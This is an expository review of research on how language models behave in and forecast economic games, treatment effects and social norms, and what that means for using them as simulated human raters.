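Bin Tareaf ran the ultimatum game in batches of 50. If proposers differed from one another by about 15 points, as people do, batch averages would typically vary by about two points. For five of the twelve models, the variation between batches rounded to zero.

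One model asked 300 times gives similar answers, as one person would, so it is a mistake to treat the answers as coming from 300 people. A simulated rater that always prefers the same option would also give that option a 100% share, which implies an infinite reward gap under the Bradley–Terry formula. Researchers can restore some variety with a mix of personas fitted to human data, but they need the human data first.

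### Small changes in wording

Einwiller and colleagues included four system prompts that companies had used in real products. DeepSeek's system prompt and Grok's each made several models markedly more generous, though neither prompt is about dividing money. Gemini gave away far more when the unit was "BTC" than when it was "Bitcoin". The DeepSeek and Claude models stayed close to an even split throughout, so this kind of sensitivity isn't inevitable.

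Polachek and colleagues began their ultimatum prompt by telling the model to respond as if it were human, and in a second version they repeated that instruction near the end. The repetition raised Kimi's offers by about 30 points, Opus's by 21 and GPT-4's by 15, and lowered Sonnet's by about 7. With the repeated instruction, Sonnet offered exactly 30% in all 1,500 trials.

Most changes of format have smaller effects than this. Bin Tareaf distinguished changes of format, which present the same information differently, such as by putting a persona in a table, from changes of content, such as telling the model that it is self-interested. Changes of format had a statistically significant effect in 8 of 71 comparisons, and changes of content in 56 of 111. But format effects could be very large. One Qwen model's cooperation rate in a repeated prisoner's dilemma fell by 58 points after its two options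 swapped places in the list.

Dong, Kunievsky and Evans (2026), in *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models*, asked whether a model's behaviour under some wordings predicts its behaviour under another. They wrote 40 descriptions of each of seven decision problems, all with the same payoffs. For each model, they fitted a simple rule that predicts its choices from the payoffs alone, using some of the descriptions, and applied the rule to a description they had held back. They compared the result with that of a rule fitted to the held-back description itself. Each rule produces a distribution of pairs, made up of a predicted choice and an actual choice, and the measure of failure is the total variation distance between the two distributions:

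$$\mathrm{TV}(P, Q) = \max_{A} \left| P(A) - Q(A) \right|$$

Here $P$ and $Q$ are the two distributions and $A$ is any set of pairs. A distance of 0 means the rule carries over perfectly, and 1 means the distributions don't overlap. The average distance was 0.052 for choices between lotteries but 0.525 for the dictator game, which tied with the trust game for the largest. Asking the models to reason step by step reduced the distance on average across the seven problems, but slightly increased it in the dictator game. The measure largely ignores whether a prediction is off by a little or a lot, so 0.525 does not mean that giving changes by 52 points.

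Dong and colleagues argue that a model aligned with somebody who cares only about payoffs must make the same choice however the options are described. That follows from their assumptions, but it isn't quite what we want from a simulated rater, because people respond to wording as well as payoffs. In Capraro and Vanzo's experiment, for example, people responded to the verbs "boost" and "steal". A good simulated rater would also respond to those verbs, but would ignore the difference between "BTC" and "Bitcoin".

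### A model that followed the human pattern

The best evidence in favour of simulated players comes from a different set of games. *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments* (Cera Palatsi, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues, 2025) used data from more than 500 visitors to a games festival in Barcelona. In each game, two players chose simultaneously whether to cooperate or defect. Each earned 10 points if both cooperated and 5 if both defected. The points for defecting against a cooperator and for cooperating with a defector varied, giving 121 different games. Three small open models played each game 20 times, without personas.

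| Player | Average cooperation | Correlation with people across games |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.480 | |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.402 | 0.89 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.568 | 0.79 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.722 | 0.70 |
| Nash equilibrium | 0.500 | 0.78 |

Llama cooperated less often than people, but it followed the human pattern more closely than did the Nash equilibrium, the standard prediction for self-interested players. Its typical error in a single game was about 18 points, compared with 31 for the Nash equilibrium. Some of Llama's error must be noise, because there were only 20 answers per game. Llama's closer match to people is evidence against any claim that language models can't reproduce how people respond to incentives.

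Llama's low rate of cooperation across the 121 games is weaker evidence about generosity. Cooperating is also the most profitable choice in some of the games, so perfectly selfish players would cooperate half the time on average, more often than Llama did. A low rate can therefore come from missing a profitable option as well as from selfishness.

The result also depended on how the researchers obtained the answers. When they asked Llama for a single letter, its choices looked almost random. The pattern became clearer when they asked for a long answer and had a second model extract the choice from it, and clearer still when the prompt led Llama through the reasoning. It came close to the human pattern only after the second model also discarded answers with logical mistakes.

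Cera Palatsi and colleagues also revised the instructions over several rounds, for example to stop the models from trying to beat the other player. Each step is sensible, but the human results were already available while they refined the method, so it may work less well on new games. They have published Llama's choices for 320 games that people had not yet played, along with a plan for testing them, which would show whether this is the case.

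The same small Llama model behaved differently in three studies. It cooperated slightly less than people did in Cera Palatsi and colleagues' games. In Bin Tareaf's repeated prisoner's dilemma, it cooperated in 94% of rounds, while people cooperate 20% to 50% of the time. In the third study, a dictator game, it gave the other player almost half.

### Adjusting generosity inside the model

That last figure comes from *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which looked for the source of the giving inside the model. Llama received two prompts that differed only in whether they called it a "generous" or a "selfish" decision maker. It gave 49.1% when called generous and 22.1% when called selfish. With neither word, it gave 46.4%, very close to the "generous" result. The "selfish" result is closer to Engel's human average than the default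 is.

The researchers then used sparse autoencoders, additional networks that break a model's internal activity into separate features, many of which correspond to recognisable ideas. From more than eight million features, they picked the 2,048 that best distinguished the generous prompt from the selfish one and divided some of them into groups. The group that mattered most, with about 330 features, tends to be active when the model works on problems that need several steps of reasoning. When the researchers kept the generous prompt but set these features to their values under the selfish one, giving fell by 10.3 points. Doing the same to an equal number of randomly chosen unclassified features lowered giving by only 0.6 points.

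They also combined the differences into a vector $f$ that they could add to the model's internal state $h$ while it was answering a neutral prompt:

$$h' = h + \alpha f$$

A positive $\alpha$ (a setting here, not the Fehr–Schmidt weight) moved giving towards an even split, and a negative one moved it towards zero. The same vector shifted choices in the ultimatum, public-goods and trust games in the expected direction. It barely changed the answers to three short arithmetic puzzles, so it doesn't simply raise or lower every number.

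A developer with human data from the dictator game could in principle correct a model that is too generous by lowering $\alpha$ until it gave 28% on average. But in the trust game, the unadjusted Llama sends only 16.4% of its money to the other player, compared with the human average of 50% that Bin Tareaf uses. This model therefore needs to be less generous in one game and more generous in the other, which no single setting of $\alpha$ can achieve. At $\alpha = -1$, the amount it sends in the trust game falls to 2.8%.

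Improving the average would also leave the other two problems unsolved. One setting of $\alpha$ gives one typical player, not a varied population. A developer could use a different setting for each simulated person, but would have to fit the mix of settings to human data. A fixed shift probably wouldn't stop a model from reacting to a repeated sentence or a new system prompt.

Zhang and colleagues changed only what the model chose as a player. A natural next experiment would adjust the same features while the model compares two pieces of advice about sharing money. If its ratings also changed, that would be direct evidence that the model's generosity as a player carries over to its ratings.

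## How well models forecast other behavioural experiments

GPT-4's forecasts for the standard dictator games were too generous on average and almost unrelated to how people's giving varied between games. Models do much better at predicting treatment effects. A treatment effect is the difference an intervention makes, such as the change in support for a policy after people read a message about it. Models can often predict which interventions will work best, but they tend to get the size of the effect wrong. They can also predict an effect well even if they can't predict how people behave without the intervention.

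### Seventy survey experiments

In a 2026 *Nature* study, Ashokkumar, Hewitt, Ghezae and Willer collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 469 treatment effects and 119,330 participants. According to an article about the study by the economist Steve Bickley, they described hypothetical respondents to GPT-4, gave it the messages and questions from each experiment, and asked how those people would answer. GPT-4's predicted effect was the difference between the simulated answers in two conditions.

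GPT-4's predicted effects correlated strongly with the real ones. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, an earlier working paper by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, the correlation was 0.85 across 476 effects and 0.90 for unpublished studies, which GPT-4 couldn't have seen in training. In the *Nature* version, GPT-4 was about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of people, and combining the two was more accurate than using either alone.

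The researchers also tested GPT-4 on 15 megastudies, very large experiments that compare many treatments at once. Its predictions for those 606 effects were less accurate, but so were the pooled forecasts of experts. Woike reports a smaller test, in which GPT-4's forecasts for one large study of emotions and gender correlated 0.89 with the results, compared with 0.87 for a group of 119 experts and 0.07 for GPT-3.5.

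GPT-4 was much worse at predicting the size of effects. According to Bickley, it predicted effects around twice as large as the real ones. Its forecasts for Kuang and Bicchieri's dictator games look like an extreme case, because it predicted that moral wording would greatly increase giving when the wording had almost no effect.

### Correct rankings and wrong levels

One model could easily produce both a correlation of 0.85 and an average that is twelve points too high. In the following invented example, researchers test three messages meant to make dictators more generous.

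| Condition | Observed giving | Forecast giving | Observed effect | Forecast effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No message | 30% | 50% | | |
| Message A | 31% | 52% | +1 | +2 |
| Message B | 33% | 56% | +3 | +6 |
| Message C | 35% | 60% | +5 | +10 |

The forecasts rank the messages correctly, and the correlation between forecast and observed effects is 1. But every forecast effect is twice the observed one, and every forecast of giving is at least 20 points too high. A charity using these forecasts would pick the right message but could easily misjudge whether message C was worth its cost.

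Let $m_1$ be average giving with a message and $m_0$ average giving without one, and let a hat mark the forecast of each. The error in the forecast effect is

$$(\hat{m}_1 - m_1) - (\hat{m}_0 - m_0)$$

For message C this is 25 − 20 = 5 points. If the forecast had been 20 points too high in both conditions, the errors would have cancelled and the forecast effect would have been exactly right.

Studies of treatment effects therefore can't show whether a model overestimates generosity by a constant amount, as GPT-4 nearly did for most of Capraro and Vanzo's verbs. Halving GPT-4's predicted effects would correct their size in the table above but leave the forecast for people who saw no message 20 points too high.

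### Treatment effects in economics

Much newer models seem to exaggerate effects less. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave six models the registered plans of economics experiments and asked them to predict the results without internet access. She tested each model only on papers whose results first appeared after its training data ended. The full sample had 1,459 questions from 36 papers. The newest model, GPT-6 Astra, answered the 862 questions from the 21 papers released since May 2026.

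Astra's median error was 0.053 standard deviations, which is less than one point on a test where scores have a standard deviation of 15 points. But most interventions in economics have small effects, so even a simple guess can have a small error. Forecasting the average effect in the other papers gives a median error of 0.082. Astra's advantage was smaller on mean error, which large misses affect more: 0.098 for Astra against 0.122 for the simple guess.

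Some of Astra's apparent error comes from noise in the experimental results. An experiment with few participants may report an effect of 0.2 when the true effect is 0.1, so a perfect forecast would appear to be off by 0.1. Where papers gave enough information, Vivalt subtracted the square of each result's standard error from the squared forecast error. After this correction, Astra's mean squared error was 0.0145, which corresponds to a typical miss of about 0.12 standard deviations. The simple guess had a mean squared error of 0.0323, or a typical miss of about 0.18 standard deviations.

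Vivalt also fitted lines relating the forecasts to the results. The slope for Astra was 0.86, so an effect forecast to be 0.10 larger than another was typically about 0.09 larger. Forecasts twice as large as the real effects would give a slope of about 0.5. The improvement over GPT-4 may be due to the method as well as the model, since Vivalt asked for the effect directly, while Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate respondents.

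The models also estimated their own uncertainty well. Vivalt asked each model for a range that should contain the result 80% of the time. For five of the six models, between 75% and 83% of results fell inside the range. For GPT-5.1, the oldest, 65% did. The models gave wider ranges for results that turned out to be harder to predict. GPT-4's margins in the dictator game were much worse, though its prompt was vaguer.

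The test's main weakness is selection. The plans produced 14,103 questions, but Vivalt could use only about a tenth of them, mostly because the papers didn't report a result that matched the question. She points out that experiments with detailed plans may also be the easiest to forecast. No human forecasters answered the same questions, so although the models beat simple rules, the test doesn't show whether they beat economists.

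### Experiments on groups

*Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model can also predict what people decide after talking to one another, using three foreign-policy experiments by Kertzer and colleagues. In one, people chose how to respond to an epidemic after reading about either the lives a policy would save or the lives that would be lost. Some people decided alone, some discussed it as equals, and some advised a leader who decided. Zhu, Hu and colleagues recreated the groups with one copy of GPT-4o for each participant, each with a persona taken from the original survey.

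GPT-4o reached the right conclusion about all three effects among people who decided alone. For groups, the simulated effect matched the direction of the human effect in five of six comparisons. That is a fairly weak result, because coin flips would do at least as well 11% of the time. When Zhu and colleagues also required the simulated and human results to agree on statistical significance, the score fell to four of six.

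The forecasts were less accurate on the sizes of the effects. Among people who decided alone, GPT-4o missed the human effects by 0.224 on average, on the experiments' own scales. In a separate comparison, estimates of the effects from a random quarter of the human participants had an average error of about 0.086. Adding GPT-4o's simulated answers, with the weight chosen to suit the data, lowered this to about 0.085. When the human sample was unrepresentative, which is when simulated answers ought to be most useful, adding them made the estimates worse on average.

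GPT-4o also couldn't tell which people would respond most to a treatment. Zhu and colleagues checked 108 combinations of a treatment and a personal trait. The human and simulated results agreed in 91 of them, but in all 91 the trait made no significant difference. The simulation missed all six cases in which a trait did matter among people, and it found eleven differences that weren't in the human data.

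### Realistic answers and wrong effects

A developer with no experiment to check against might instead check whether simulated answers look like real ones. Li and Ji (2026) tested whether this works in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*. They used an experiment in which 59,508 people in 62 countries received one of 11 messages or exercises about climate change, or none, and then reported their beliefs, support for climate policies and behaviour. Three small models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku) simulated each participant from a profile.

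Li and Ji compared the models with two statistical methods fitted to human answers. On a 100-point scale, the models' simulated answers were off from the real person's answer by 24 to 26 points, only slightly worse than the statistical methods' 23 to 24. But the models' predicted treatment effects were off by about 9 points, compared with a little over 4 for the statistical methods. Across countries, how realistic a model's answers were had almost no correlation (0.10) with how accurately it predicted effects.

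This result follows because a treatment effect is the difference between two averages. A person's simulated answer can be 25 points off without changing the estimated effect, as long as the error is the same with and without the message. But if the average is 4 points too high with the message and 4 points too low without it, the estimated effect is 8 points too high.

Choosing a prompt only for its realism would usually have made estimates of the treatment effect less accurate. The most realistic answers came from a prompt that included real answers from similar people, but this prompt increased the error in the treatment effect in eight out of nine cases. For Claude's predictions of behaviour, the error rose from 8 points to 44. A different prompt, which asked the model to reason from a person's values to their beliefs and then to their actions, reduced the error in eight out of nine cases.

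The models did worst at predicting behaviour, as opposed to attitudes. Among real participants, belief in climate change was only weakly correlated with taking action (0.11). GPT-4o-mini's simulated participants acted on their beliefs much more, with a correlation of 0.39, which rose to 0.75 with the prompt about values. This can't be the main reason the predicted effects were wrong, though, because the prompt that strengthened this link most also gave the most accurate effects overall.

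### When a model states its confidence

Vivalt's results suggest that developers could ask a model to state its confidence and collect human data only where that confidence is low. *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (Wang, Deng and Yang, 2026) found much worse calibration on another task, in which eight models scored texts for 14 qualities, such as politeness and formality, and stated how likely each score was to be close to the one people had given. This task is closer to a simulated rater's job than anything in Vivalt's test, though it does not involve forecasting an experiment.

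The researchers grouped the answers by stated confidence and measured the gap between that confidence and the share of scores that were in fact close enough:

$$\text{error} = \sum_{m} \frac{n_m}{n}\,\left|\text{share correct}_m - \text{average confidence}_m\right|$$

Here $n_m$ is the number of answers in group $m$ and $n$ is the total. GPT-5-mini's ranking of the texts was closest to people's, but its calibration error was 0.466. A model that always claimed to be 90% sure but was right 43% of the time would have about the same error. The other models' stated confidence had errors from 0.34 to 0.54. Confidence calculated from the probabilities that a model assigned to its own words was better calibrated, but the lowest error was 0.18.

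Relying on a model's confidence can make estimates less accurate. Wang and colleagues had GPT-5-nano judge whether sentences from the US central bank's meetings favoured tighter or looser policy, then estimated how the bank's position moved with inflation. The slope was 0.086 with human labels, 0.048 with GPT-5-nano's labels, and 0.026 with only the sentences on which the model was more than 90% confident.

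Statistical corrections reduced the calibration error to a few hundredths in many cases, but they needed about 1,000 human-labelled texts per dataset. They also tended to give every answer nearly the same confidence. A model that is right 60% of the time and always assigns 60% confidence is well calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a developer decide which answers to check.

It isn't clear why Vivalt's models did so much better. They were mostly larger and newer, and they gave a range for an average result rather than a confidence in one score for one text. A developer can't assume that a model with well-calibrated error bars on experiments will also report low confidence when its ratings are wrong.

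### Predictions that people are too rational

The errors so far have had no consistent direction apart from exaggeration. But in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) found an error with a clear direction, which seems to be the opposite of the one in the dictator game.

Researchers asked five models to predict how people choose between gambles, using up to 9,831 problems that participants had answered. For example, given a choice between $50 for certain and a 60% chance of $100, someone who maximises expected value takes the gamble, which is worth $60 on average, but many people prefer the certain $50. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step before predicting, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with always choosing the higher expected value, while people's actual choices had a correlation of only 0.48.

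Reasoning made the predictions follow people's choices more closely in one sense and less closely in another.

| Model | Correlation with people, without reasoning | With reasoning | Mean squared error, without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.128 | 0.197 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.114 | 0.163 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.137 | 0.160 |
| GPT-4o | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.199 | 0.164 |

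For three of the four models, reasoning improved the correlation but increased the error. Part of the increase arose because the researchers took one reasoned answer per problem, so each prediction was that either everybody or nobody would choose an option. If 65% of people choose it, a prediction of 100% has a squared error of 0.35², or about 0.12, even though it picks the more popular option. But the predictions still looked too rational when the researchers asked the models for the percentage directly. In a side experiment, GPT-4o predicted less rational choices for monkeys than for people, and its predictions for monkeys were closer to what people did.

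Like the models, people tend to assume, mistakenly, that others choose rationally. In a second test, the models saw what somebody had chosen and inferred what that person liked. GPT-4o's inferences had a correlation of 0.97 with those of human participants. A simulated rater could therefore agree closely with human raters about what a person's choice reveals, even when both are wrong about that person.

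It is unclear whether the newest models still make this error, because the recent evidence is mostly about their own choices. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) found that frontier reasoning models came close to maximising expected value when choosing between gambles, while the choices of models built for conversation were harder to describe. Bini and Jin (2026) found that larger and more advanced models behaved more like people in tasks about preferences but often gave rational answers in tasks about beliefs. A model that gambles rationally may not expect others to do the same, so settling the question would require repeating Liu and colleagues' prediction task with a current model.

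### Can a model think people both too rational and too generous?

If being rational means making as much money as possible for oneself, the two errors conflict. A model that assumed everyone was rational in this sense would forecast that people give 0% in the dictator game, but GPT-4 forecast 42.4%. GPT-5.2's trust game forecasts fit that assumption better, because they had people returning less than they really do.

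Economists usually use "rational" in a weaker sense, to mean that people pursue their goals consistently, whatever those goals are. A dictator with a beta of 0.6 who splits ten dollars evenly is rational in this sense. Liu and colleagues' gambles affected only the person choosing, so the choices can't show whether someone who calculates well is selfish or generous. A model might expect people to calculate well when only their own money is at stake and still expect them to share when their choice affects somebody else's.

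Models cooperated more than people in these experiments when they made the choices themselves. *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (2025) found that groups of models had very high "collective rationality", cooperated more than people do and varied less. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), models generally cooperated more than people over 100 rounds, and the difference was especially large when their opponents kept changing. A selfish player has the least reason to cooperate in that setting, because opponents have little chance to return the favour. The paper also cites a one-shot version in which GPT-3.5 cooperated 65% of the time and people 37%, although betraying the other player always gives a higher payoff in that game.

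Both errors may occur because models forecast the behaviour of idealised people, who calculate correctly, act on their beliefs and treat strangers well. Liu and colleagues suggest that books and articles may give a misleading impression of people because editors remove mistakes from them. The large amount of writing about how people should treat strangers could similarly distort forecasts of generosity. The simulated people who acted on their climate beliefs also fit this explanation.

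GPT-4's forecasts for the dictator game fit less well with the idea that models predict how an idealised person would act, because such a person would presumably split the money evenly rather than give it all away. Guessing explains those forecasts better, but it can't explain predictions about gambles that follow expected value almost perfectly. The two errors may therefore have different causes, even in models from the same company.

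To help separate these explanations, researchers could ask one model to forecast dictator games with and without step-by-step reasoning. Such reasoning made most of Liu and colleagues' models predict far more rational choices. If reasoning lowered the predicted giving towards zero, the model would be treating rational people as selfish. If it moved the predictions towards an even split, that would support the idealised picture.

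## What people do, what they approve of and what they expect of others

GPT-4 overestimates how much people give in the dictator game. That is a flaw in a simulated rater only if a value learner should reproduce what people do in the game, which is doubtful because people don't always do what they think they ought to do.

Researchers who study social norms distinguish between what people do, what they approve of and what they expect of others. *The emergence of altruism as a social norm* credits the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri with the distinction between empirical expectations, which are beliefs about what others will do, and normative expectations, which are beliefs about what others expect of us. A person asked about both for the same game can give a different number for each.

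### Paying people to agree about what is appropriate

People who are asked what is appropriate can give an answer that makes them look good. Krupka and Weber, in *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games* (2013), instead paid people to match each other's answers. They described a ten-dollar dictator game to 107 people who never played it, and had them rate each of the 11 possible gifts on a four-point scale from "very socially inappropriate" to "very socially appropriate". At the end, they picked one gift at random and paid an extra $5 or $10 to anyone who had given it the most common rating in the session. Participants therefore did best by giving the rating they expected from the others, even if they disagreed with it.

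Krupka and Weber scored the four ratings as −1, −1/3, 1/3 and 1. They also had 52 students play the same game privately with real money.

| Gift out of $10 | Average rating | Dictators who gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.80 | 31% |
| $1 to $4 | from −0.64 to +0.14 | 46% |
| $5 | +0.87 | 15% |
| $6 to $10 | from +0.57 down to +0.18 | 8% |

Eighty-three percent of the raters called the even split "very appropriate", but only 8 of the 52 dictators chose it. The average gift was $2.46.

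Approval also falls when people give away more than half, and raters agree less about those gifts. 43% of raters called giving away all ten dollars "very appropriate", and 26% called it "very inappropriate". *It pays to be nice, but not really nice*, a study of 1,240 people in seven countries, likewise found an asymmetry in how people judge selfish and generous gifts to a stranger, with fairly small differences between cultures.

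Erkut, Nosenzo and Sefton (2015), in *Identifying social norms using coordination games*, used the same method with dictators, recipients and people with no part in the game. All three groups reported the same norm, so approval of sharing doesn't seem to depend on whether the money is one's own. Dictators who keep the money also seem to know what others think of keeping it.

### The same preferences with and without a cost

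Krupka and Weber assume that people care about money and about doing what others consider appropriate. If a dictator keeps $x$ dollars and the gift has the average rating $N$, her utility is

$$u = w x + \gamma N$$

They estimated $w$ at 0.656 and $\gamma$ at 1.858 from their dictators' choices, using a version of the Bradley–Terry formula for more than two options. Splitting the money evenly instead of keeping it all raises the rating by 1.67, which is worth 1.67 × 1.858 / 0.656, or about $4.73, to the typical dictator. The even split costs her $5, so she would slightly prefer to keep the money.

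In a second version of the game, both players started with five dollars and the dictator could give or take up to five. The possible outcomes were the same, but raters disapproved more of taking five dollars (−0.90) than of giving nothing in the first version, and approved slightly more of keeping the even split (+0.93). By the same arithmetic, the even split is now worth about $5.18 to the dictator, slightly more than the $5 it costs. Among dictators who left the other player no more than half, the share choosing the even split rose from 17% to 37%. The Fehr–Schmidt model can't explain this change because it depends only on final amounts.

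These estimates also show how much the choice of target matters for a value learner. Suppose dictators choose between keeping ten dollars and splitting the money evenly. The money favours keeping everything by 3.28 and the norm favours the even split by 3.10, so the formula predicts that 46% will split. An uninvolved rater has no money at stake, so only the norm's 3.10 applies. If she weighs appropriateness as dictators do, she prefers the even split 96% of the time.

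A reward model fitted to the dictators' choices would therefore score selfishness slightly above equality, and one fitted to the raters' judgements would score equality far above selfishness. This difference arises without any language model, from people who have the same values throughout. (The 96% is only illustrative, since nobody estimated how much weight uninvolved raters put on appropriateness.)

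### When an uninvolved person divides the money

A rating of +0.87 for the even split doesn't mean that everybody would impose it. Almås, Cappelen and colleagues' 60-country experiment is a better guide to what people would impose, because its spectators divided real money between two other people. When a lottery had picked the winner, the remaining inequality $e$ averaged 0.366. The poorer worker's share is $(1 - e)/2$, so the unlucky worker ended up with about 32% of the money. When the winner had worked better, the poorer worker got about 16%.

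The lottery version is closer to a dictator game, where the dictator has usually done nothing to earn the endowment. The 32% is only slightly above Engel's average of 28% for dictators and well below GPT-4's forecast. Averaged over the world, people with no money at stake also left a good deal of inequality, so it's too simple to say that people give about 30% but endorse 50%.

But the comparison isn't exact. The lottery winner already had six dollars before the spectator decided, and some spectators may have been reluctant to take any of it away. They also couldn't give the poorer worker more than half, which pulls the average down. And 32% is an average over many spectators who split the money evenly and many who changed nothing, in proportions that vary greatly between Norway and China. Still, the spectators made real decisions about other people's money, while Krupka and Weber's participants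 only predicted each other's opinions.

### How well people forecast each other

GPT-4's forecasts look less odd beside people's forecasts. In *Humans expect generosity*, Brañas-Garza, Rodríguez-Lara and Sánchez (2017) collected 255 guesses about what a dictator had given, mostly from students in Spain. In most of the six conditions, the dictator had €10 to divide, and participants earned €5 for a correct guess and €1 for a guess that was off by €1. The most common guess was an even split, at 34%, and only 10% guessed that the dictator had given nothing. Based on the paper's regression, the average guess was about 37% of the money.

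In four conditions the guesses matched actual giving well. In the other two, people expected dictators to give more than they did. One was a game in Mexico with unusually high stakes. In the other, the dictators had played in an earlier experiment and the recipients never saw them. The guesses were about the same in all six conditions, but dictators gave less in these two. GPT-4's forecasts had a similar but larger error in the standard games, where they didn't follow the changes in actual giving.

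The payment rule may have raised the guesses. It rewards naming the single most likely gift, so somebody who thinks a third of dictators split evenly and the rest give various smaller amounts should guess half, even though she expects a lower average. People also seem to base their guesses on their own behavior, since half of the dictators who guessed another dictator's gift named the amount they themselves had given.

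Outside the dictator game, people are often too pessimistic about others. The Optimist Daily's *Today's Solutions* (2026) reports on an experiment, published in *Science*, with more than 100,000 people in 125 countries. Each could cooperate with an anonymous person from the same country at a cost to themselves. 69% did, but participants guessed that only 47% of their fellow citizens would. According to PsyPost, people also overestimate how much others lie and cheat.

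People can misjudge a treatment effect, too. In *Acute hunger does not always undermine prosociality*, dictators gave €2.67 after lunch and €2.60 before it. Researchers told 197 other people the first figure and asked them to guess the second, and the average guess was €1.96. The guessers expected hunger to reduce giving by 71 cents, but it reduced giving by only 7. They overestimated the effect about tenfold, whereas GPT-4 typically doubles treatment effects.

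People therefore have no single bias about one another that a model could have learned from them. On cooperation, people in the 125-country experiment erred in the opposite direction from the GPT model that Bauer and colleagues studied. A developer who replaced a model's forecasts with people's forecasts might just exchange one error for another, and would do better to collect data on what people actually do.

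### How well models predict what people approve of

If approval is the right target, models start from a stronger position. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) combined 37 behaviours with 15 situations to get 555 scenarios, such as laughing at a job interview or reading in church. Americans rated how appropriate each one was on a scale from 0 to 9, and four models predicted the average ratings.

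| Model | Share of variation explained | Average error | People with a larger error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 89% | 0.68 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not given here | 0.76 | 99.5% |
| GPT-5 | 91% | 0.81 | 99.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 82% | 0.87 | 98.0% |

GPT-4.5 came closer to the average rating than any of the 555 participants. But the comparison favours the models, because they predicted the average while the participants gave their own ratings. Somebody who thinks singing on a bus is fine has not made a mistake when others disagree. A 2026 follow-up, *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms*, removed this advantage by asking 320 people to estimate the average too. Six models still clearly outperformed the average person.

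GPT-5 did well at predicting how appropriate people found different scenarios. It was better than the older GPT-4.5 at ranking the scenarios, but worse at predicting the ratings themselves.

The models also made similar mistakes. Three of the four rated reading in church as much less appropriate than people did, perhaps because they pictured a novel and people pictured a hymn book. The correlation between two models' errors was about 0.49 on average. If $k$ models have equally large errors with correlation $\rho$, averaging them multiplies the typical error by

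$$\sqrt{\rho + \frac{1 - \rho}{k}}$$

When the models' errors have a correlation of $\rho = 0.49$, averaging four models reduces the typical error by only about 21%, and no number of models can reduce it by more than 30%. In the follow-up, individual people made much worse estimates than the models, but their errors differed from person to person, so averaging made their estimates much more accurate. Combining people's estimates with the models' worked best.

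None of the 555 scenarios involves sharing money, and all the raters were American. *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* (Dolan, 2026) describes a test with less favorable results, in which Zewail and colleagues asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o how the average person in each of 48 countries would answer a questionnaire about moral values. Compared with the answers of 90,802 people, the models overestimated moral concern in Western countries and underestimated it elsewhere. In most countries, they also underestimated how much people value equality. A model can apparently overestimate how much people give while underestimating how much they value equality, so its generous forecasts do not simply reflect what it predicts people value.

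In law, a model's task would clearly be to predict people's judgements, because courts often ask what a reasonable person would think. Arbel (2025), in *The Generative Reasonable Person*, used models to replicate three published studies of how ordinary people judge negligence, consent and contracts. This use requires stable verdicts, but Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models changed their moral judgements when the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" were changed to "(A)" and "(B)".

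### What people want from a model that divides their money

Human raters may not hold an AI assistant to the standard they apply to people. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, tested this with Krupka and Weber's method and a representative sample of 1,153 people in Britain. Half of them rated the ways a person could divide £10 with a stranger. The other half rated the same divisions made by a language model to which a person had delegated the decision.

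The even split had the highest rating in both groups. But people judged eight of the 11 divisions less appropriate when a model made them, including every division that favoured the dictator. The drop was largest for giving £4, at 0.21 on the scale from −1 to 1. The rating for the even split fell by 0.20, so people must have disapproved partly of the delegation, not just of stinginess. The rating for giving away the whole £10 did not fall.

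A second experiment, with 1,505 Americans, suggests that this doesn't mean people want models to be more generous than humans. Participants rated how appropriate it is to refuse an offer in the ultimatum game. They rated refusing a low offer about equally appropriate whether a person or a model had made the offer, but they rated refusing an offer of more than half as more appropriate when it came from a model. Niszczota and Antoniou conclude that people don't want a model to be ungenerous when it alone decides, or too generous at the expense of the person it acts for.

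Schmidt, Bonati and colleagues (2024), in *GPT-3.5 altruistic advice is sensitive to reciprocal concerns*, asked GPT-3.5, an early model, how much a dictator with €10 should give. Its average suggestion was €6.44, which is more than twice what people usually give and more than the gift they approve of most.

### How models judge people who refuse to help

Norms are harder to apply when the recipient has behaved badly. In *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, Pires, Samson and colleagues (2026) gave 21 models 43,200 short descriptions of one person helping or refusing to help another. To help, the first person had to give up something, and the second gained more than the first lost. The prompt included the second person's reputation, good or bad, and the model had to decide which reputation the first person now deserved.

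Nearly all the models agreed that helping a recipient with a good reputation was good and refusing was bad, but they disagreed widely when the recipient had a bad reputation. Pires and colleagues simulated how much cooperation each of the four simplest reputation rules would produce if everybody followed it and knew everyone's reputation.

| Rule | Helping a bad person | Refusing a bad person | Cooperation |
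|---|---|---|---|
| Image score | good | bad | 51% |
| Simple standing | good | good | 75% |
| Stern judging | bad | good | 96% |
| Shunning | bad | bad | 24% |

Most models fell between image score and simple standing, and newer versions tended to move towards simple standing. Llama 3.3 70B came close to stern judging, which did best in this simulation. Llama's norm produced almost no cooperation when people instead held private and conflicting opinions of each other. Adding instructions to the prompt shifted some models' judgements, but not reliably.

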